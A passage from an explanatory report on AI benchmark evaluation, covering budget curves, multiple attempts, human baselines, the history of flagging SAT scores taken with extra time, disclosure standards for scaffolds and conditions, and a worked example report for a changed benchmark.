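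A score-against-budget curve shows how many tasks a model solves as its budget grows. Here are two invented models. Model A solves easy tasks cheaply but soon stops improving, while Model B needs more money and eventually solves more:

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 30% | 16% |
| $1 | 48% | 40% |
| $2 | 53% | 53% |
| $4 | 56% | 64% |
| $8 | 58% | 71% |

Model A leads by 8 points with a limit of $1, but Model B leads by 8 points with a limit of $4. Both results are correct, but a leaderboard that published only one of them would not show that the ranking depends on the limit. The curves also show the cost of reaching a given score with each model. Model A reaches 50% for about $1.25 per task and Model B for about $1.67, but only Model B can reach 65%.

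The number of attempts is another kind of budget, and the BrowseComp results provide two measured points for each model. The score for one attempt is an average over four:

| Model, with tools | One attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 69.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 73.0% |

DeepSeek is slightly ahead with one attempt and MiniMax with four. Both gaps are small enough that chance could have produced the reversal. Still, such reversals are easy to explain. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

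1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 60% however many attempts it gets, while a model with a 50% chance on every task scores 50% with one attempt and about 94% with four, if any correct attempt counts. But the higher score is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer among the four.

The slope of the curve shows how much the exact limit matters. In the SAT experiment, scores on the verbal questions barely rose with 50% more time, so a slightly different limit would have changed them little. If an AI model's curve is still rising steeply at the largest budget tested, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. This matters most to a safety evaluator, who needs to know what someone with more money could achieve with the model. A company that will spend at most $1 per task can use the score at $1, because it only needs to know what the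 model can do within that limit.

An evaluator can often draw the curve from one set of long runs by recording how much each run had spent when it finished. This works only if the model isn't told its budget, because it may work differently when told it has $1 than when told it has $8. If the model is told, each budget needs its own runs. When a test's limit changes, an evaluator can use a curve that covers both the old and new limits to compare models at either one, which isn't possible with two single scores.

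### Matching conditions for human baselines

A human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks, depends on tools, time and instructions just as a model's score does. In *LiveBrowseComp*, people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. They worked under the same conditions on both, so this is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people.

The 31% is much weaker evidence about how people compare with AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 43.2% on the new questions, but both it and the people had web search, and only the model had a code interpreter. The people had to work for at least two hours before giving up, while the models had a limit of 250 steps. The researchers had also removed every question that any of three people solved within 30 minutes, which lowers the human score. They did not similarly remove questions that a model solved quickly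 with search.

To compare people and models more fairly, the evaluator should give both the same questions, tools, answer format and number of attempts, and tell both whether to guess when unsure. Time is harder to match because an hour of human work has no natural equivalent in tokens, but both can be converted to money. Two hours of a person's time at $50 an hour costs $100, which would pay for 25 model runs at $4 each, although someone would still have to choose among the 25 answers. Plotting the scores of both people and models against cost avoids picking a single exchange rate.

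The conditions under which people are tested should also depend on the claim. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace its analysts should compare it with analysts using their usual software. If the analysts normally use an AI assistant, their performance with it needs a separate test. Peh and colleagues cite research in which a model's score alone was not enough to predict how accurate people would be when they used it.

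### Claims that survive each change

| Change | Claim that survives | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a code interpreter | The model's reasoning, on questions where code only does the arithmetic. On the rest, only what the model can do with the interpreter. | Find out what a simple program can solve alone, and report each group of questions with and without the tool. |
| Adding search to a test of knowledge | How well the model answers with access to the web, but not how much it remembers | Run the same models without search, read the search records and rescore both runs without the exposed questions. |
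| Moving a search test to fresh questions | How well the model finds recent information, but not whether it has improved since the old test | Check that scores without tools are near zero, and give the same people both sets of questions. |
| Changing the search engine or document collection | Rankings within each version | Run several models with both versions and look for answers that only one of them exposes. |
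| Raising a token or step limit | The same skill as before, if the old limit rarely mattered | Count the runs that reached the old limit, and test every model with both limits on a sample of tasks. |
| Changing a money limit | What each system achieves at the stated price | Record prices and their date, and plot scores over a range that includes both limits. |
| Allowing more attempts | Whether the model can solve the task at least once | Report the score for one attempt too, and state who or what selects the final answer. |
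| Changing the tools or time of a human baseline | How people perform under the new conditions | Test people again, and match the model's tools, instructions and attempts before comparing the two. |

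## Reporting scores from changed tests

Readers can judge which comparisons are still valid after a test changes only if the evaluator tells them what changed and how it affected scores. The United States had a long dispute over how much to tell colleges about students who received extra time on admissions tests. Testing companies used to mark, or "flag," those students' scores, but stopped after a lawsuit.

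### The end of flagged scores

For decades, ETS put an asterisk next to scores from "nonstandard testing conditions" and warned that these scores might not accurately reflect the test taker's ability, according to Education Week (2001). On the SAT, ETS flagged only scores earned with extended time, as Education Next's *Disabling the SAT* explains.

*Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests* (Sireci, 2004) quotes the testing profession's 1999 standards, which told testers not to flag a score from a changed test if they had credible evidence that it was comparable with standard scores. Without such evidence, testers were to describe the change, if the law allowed. The standards did not define how much evidence was enough.

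Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, a business school admissions test, with extra time and a computer with a trackball. ETS flagged his scores, and he sued in July 1999, arguing that the flag was discriminatory. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service*, the judge dismissed one claim in March 2000 and let the others proceed. ETS settled that December and agreed to stop flagging scores on the GMAT and several other tests.

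The settlement also set up an expert panel on the SAT, which the College Board owns. In 2002 the panel voted 4 to 2 against flags, and the College Board dropped them from 1 October 2003. The ACT adopted the same policy. Flags remained on law school admissions test scores until a 2014 legal settlement, announced in the Justice Department's *Law School Admission Council Agrees to Systemic Reforms and $7.73 Million Payment*.

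The College Board admitted no liability in its agreement with Breimhorst and two disability groups, *Settlement Agreement and Full and Final Release of Claims* (2002). The agreement ended flags for an accommodation but expressly left open any claims about flags for a modification, which changes the construct.

### Whether extra time kept SAT scores comparable

Much of the argument was about predictive validity, or how well a score predicts a later outcome, in this case first-year college grades. If extra time inflates scores, students who receive it should earn lower grades than their scores predict.

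*The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002) sets out the panel majority's case. Among people with learning disabilities who had extra time, men earned grades 0.21 standard deviations lower than predicted and women 0.02 lower. The gap for Black men was 0.22, and nobody flagged their scores. The majority concluded that the flag singled out one group.

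Education Next replies that a flag describes the test, not the student, and that the other groups took the standard test. This is a good reply, because a similar error in another group may have a different cause, so it can't show that extra time is harmless. But the men's lower grades don't show that extra time inflated their scores, either. Gregg and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether these students also received extra time in their college exams. When Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara added high school grades to the prediction in *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities* (2002), the men did about as well as predicted and the women did better than predicted, though the sample was small.

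The majority also relied on students who took the SAT twice. Those with disabilities who had extra time only on the second attempt gained 45 points in the verbal section and 38 in mathematics. Other students, who had standard time on both attempts, gained 13 and 12. The 32-point difference in verbal gains is much larger than the gain of less than 10 points that Bridgeman and colleagues found when they gave ordinary students more time. In mathematics, the 26-point difference is close to the 20 points that ordinary students gained with more time, so the evidence of a differential boost is weaker. The students with disabilities had also chosen to request extra time, so they may not be typical.

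In a later study, *The Role of Extended Time on the SAT Reasoning Test*, Lindstrom (2006) found that the questions related to ability in the same way with standard and extended time, which supports comparing the scores. However, this method can't detect a boost from extra time that is equal on every question, because such a boost would look like higher ability.

The two testing specialists on the panel answered "no" and "not sure" when asked whether the scores were comparable. Sireci, who answered "not sure," voted to end flagging. The professional standards required evidence that the scores were comparable, but the majority looked for proof that they were not.

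Gregg and colleagues' other main argument, which does not depend on the statistics, was that a flag revealed that a student had a disability and deterred many students from asking for extra time. According to Disability Rights Advocates' *Breimhorst v. ETS* (2002), the judge called the flag a "scarlet letter".

Sireci proposed a way to protect students' privacy while keeping scores comparable. Testers would give extra time to a random sample of students without disabilities, measure how much easier it made the test, and adjust all extended-time scores accordingly. This would remove the gain that everyone gets from extra time but keep any further gain from removing an obstacle. The adjusted scores would not need a flag.

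### Which arguments apply to AI models

Stigma and privacy, the strongest reasons to stop flagging scores from changed tests, do not apply to AI models. A model has no disability to conceal, and a flag on its score won't discourage it from asking for help.

Readers of AI evaluations also need to know what a score means. Harvard's dean of admissions complained in The Harvard Crimson's *SAT Grade Reports Spark Controversy* that without flags on scores, colleges would have no way to know the conditions of the test. Someone choosing between two AI models has the same problem if one developer used a better scaffold and did not mention it.

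Leaving test conditions unreported also encourages people to seek favorable ones. Education Next reports that the share of SAT takers with accommodations rose from 0.5% in 1987 to 2%, while their average mathematics score rose by 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for other students. Newer recipients may have needed the help less, although these averages don't prove it. Similarly, a developer that doesn't have to report its test conditions can choose the ones that suit its model best.

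The SAT flag is still a poor example for AI reports to follow. Colleges could tell from it that a student had taken the test in a nonstandard way, but not how much that was likely to change the score. Flagging also relied on everyone else having taken one standard test. AI benchmarks often have no standard version, so evaluators should state the conditions for every score, including old ones.

### What an AI report should state

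| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The skill that the score measures, and whether the claim is about a model or a whole system |
| Model | Exact version, hosting company, dates of the runs, reasoning setting, and whether safeguards were on |
| Scaffold | Name and version, and how it shortens the history, retries failed steps and checks the model's work |
| Tools | What the model could and could not use, including the internet |
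| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time, money and attempts, and how many runs reached them |
| Modality | The form in which the model received the questions and gave its answers |
| Runs | The number per task, how the evaluator combined them, and the uncertainty of the result |
| Failed runs | How many stopped because of a fault in each format, and whether the evaluator repeated them, left them out or counted them as wrong |
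| Scoring | The grader's version, any corrections, and whether the evaluator also applied them to old results |

Failed runs and scoring changes are easy to overlook, but they can affect results as much as the scaffold does. Counting interrupted runs as wrong halved the largest gap in Starace's GAIA study, and grading corrections added 17 points to Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" for describing the scaffold. The card has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the scaffold records), verification, and governance (permissions and when a person must approve an action). Readers can compare two cards to see how the scaffolds differ, but not how much those differences changed the scores. To measure that, under the proposal, evaluators would run at least two models in each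 of two scaffolds, keep everything else the same, and report how many pairs of models swap ranks.

Official guidance covers many of the same details. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on benchmark evaluations, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to record the model version, hosting company, exact code version and all settings, and to keep full logs of both the model and any AI grader. But it leaves the special problems of agent evaluations, and the interpretation of results, to other documents, so it gives no rule for deciding whether scores from two scaffolds are comparable.

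The network also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation. The first number changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. These numbers help readers identify a test, but they don't show how much a change affected scores. For example, the large CORE-Bench corrections would count only as bug fixes.

The UK's AI Security Institute warns that software bugs can make a model look less capable than it is if evaluators check only its success rate. The institute increasingly analyses the records of runs as well. Its study *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* covers nine models, each given ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks, for a total of 6,390 runs. The study also describes how the scaffold works, so readers can judge the test conditions. However, it refers to the two developers only as A and B, so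 readers can't compare the results with other scores for the same models.

Evaluators should also publish results for each question where they can. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that every run already produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the average. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the version that the model received, so researchers can check how a format change affected the results on each question. Some of its datasets cover only 11 models, too few for a useful check of differential item functioning (DIF).

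### Cost, secrecy and leaked questions

Listing the conditions adds little work, even for evaluators with small budgets, because the evaluation software already stores most of them. Running models in two formats can be expensive, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. They can reasonably start by recording the conditions and saving the logs for every score, then pay for a bridge study only if someone needs to compare scores across the change.

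Developers who don't want to reveal a scaffold that gives them a commercial advantage can still publish its version, tools, limits and general method without releasing its code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts that companies compete on their scaffolds, and asks them to describe the scaffolds rather than all use the same one. If a developer won't publish even those details, its score can support a claim about the product on the day of the test, but not about the model inside it.

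Leaked questions are a more serious problem. Published questions and answers may end up in models' training data and inflate later scores. The network therefore advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Evaluators can publish useful data while keeping the questions private. They can give each question a code and release its type, its format and whether the model answered it correctly in each run. Other researchers can then compare the formats question by question and look for differential item functioning (DIF). Evaluators should not release the full responses, because models often repeat the question. Without the wording, outsiders can't tell whether a question is faulty or reveals its answer, so an independent reviewer should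 have access to the private text. The evaluator can publish that text once the test is no longer in use.

### Choosing how to report the scores

An evaluator can put all results on one scale as if nothing had changed, mark the scores from the changed test, convert the old scores, or start a separate scale:

| Form | When to use it | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | The construct is intact, and every model in the bridge study passed the equivalence test | The margin and the bridge results |
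| A marked score | The construct seems intact, but the bridge evidence is missing or inconclusive | What changed, and what is known about its effect |
| A converted score | The construct is intact, and the link predicts the scores of left-out models accurately enough for the decision | The original score, the conversion rule, the linking error and the full uncertainty |
| Two separate scales | The construct changed, or models responded too differently for a conversion | The scores of any models that took both versions |

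When deciding how to report scores from a changed test, the evaluator should first consider whether the change altered what the test measures. If it did, the evaluator should not pool the old and new scores, even if their averages agree closely. The evaluator should also write down the rule for this decision before seeing the results.

Evidence that scores are comparable for some models may not apply to others. O'Riordan and Domaleski ask states to support their claims for every relevant group of students and every accommodation. An evaluator who has tested only weak models in both formats should therefore pool scores across formats for similar models and mark the scores of stronger models.

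A mark should be temporary where possible. Once the evaluator has run enough models in both formats, they can move the marked scores into one of the other three categories. If the old models are no longer available, the mark may have to stay.

### A model report

Suppose a benchmark called LedgerCheck has 200 tasks in which an agent finds and corrects errors in company accounts. Its owner replaces scaffold 1.4 with scaffold 2.0 and runs eight models with both. Their scores are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 points higher with 2.0, an average gain of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.3.

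Model K scored 58% with the old scaffold before its developer withdrew it, so its converted score is 64%. The 95% interval is:

64 ± 2.36 × 1.3 × √(1 + 1/8) = 64 ± 3.3

The 2.36 allows for having only eight anchors. The spread of the gains already includes the noise in both scores, provided that Model K had as many runs as the anchors. The owner could publish this report:

| Item | LedgerCheck 2.0 |
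|---|---|
| Claim | How well a model corrects accounts with this scaffold, these tools and this budget |
| What changed | Scaffold 1.4 cut off long files. Scaffold 2.0 lets the model open them in parts. Three accountants agreed before the runs that neither version does any of the accounting. |
| Models | Eight anchors from five developers, all at high reasoning effort. The data file lists exact versions, hosting companies and dates. |
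| Tools and budget | Command line and spreadsheet program, no internet, 100 steps and 1 million tokens per task in both versions |
| Modality | Text only, with spreadsheets as tables of text |
| Runs | Five per task for each model in each scaffold, or 16,000 in total, in random order over the same two weeks |
| Failed runs | A server fault stopped 96 runs (51 old, 45 new), and we repeated them all. Another 210 reached the budget limit (130 old, 80 new), and we counted them as wrong. |
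| Scoring | We corrected a rule that rejected some valid dates and rescored every old run, including Model K's. |
| Bridge result | Scores rose by 4 to 8 points. Our margin was 2 points, so old and new scores are not interchangeable. |
| Conversion | Add 6 points to old scores between 30% and 72%, the range of the anchors. The linking error is 0.5 points. When we left out each anchor in turn, the conversion missed its real score by at most 2.3 points. |
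| Model K | Original score 58%, converted score 64% (95% interval 61% to 67%) |
| Comparisons that hold | Model A, which scored 78% with scaffold 2.0, is ahead of Model K. |
| Comparisons that do not hold | We cannot rank Model K against Model B, which scored 65%, or tell whether Model K would have reached a pass mark of 65%. |
| Data | Results for every run, with coded task numbers. The tasks remain private, and an outside auditor has checked them. |
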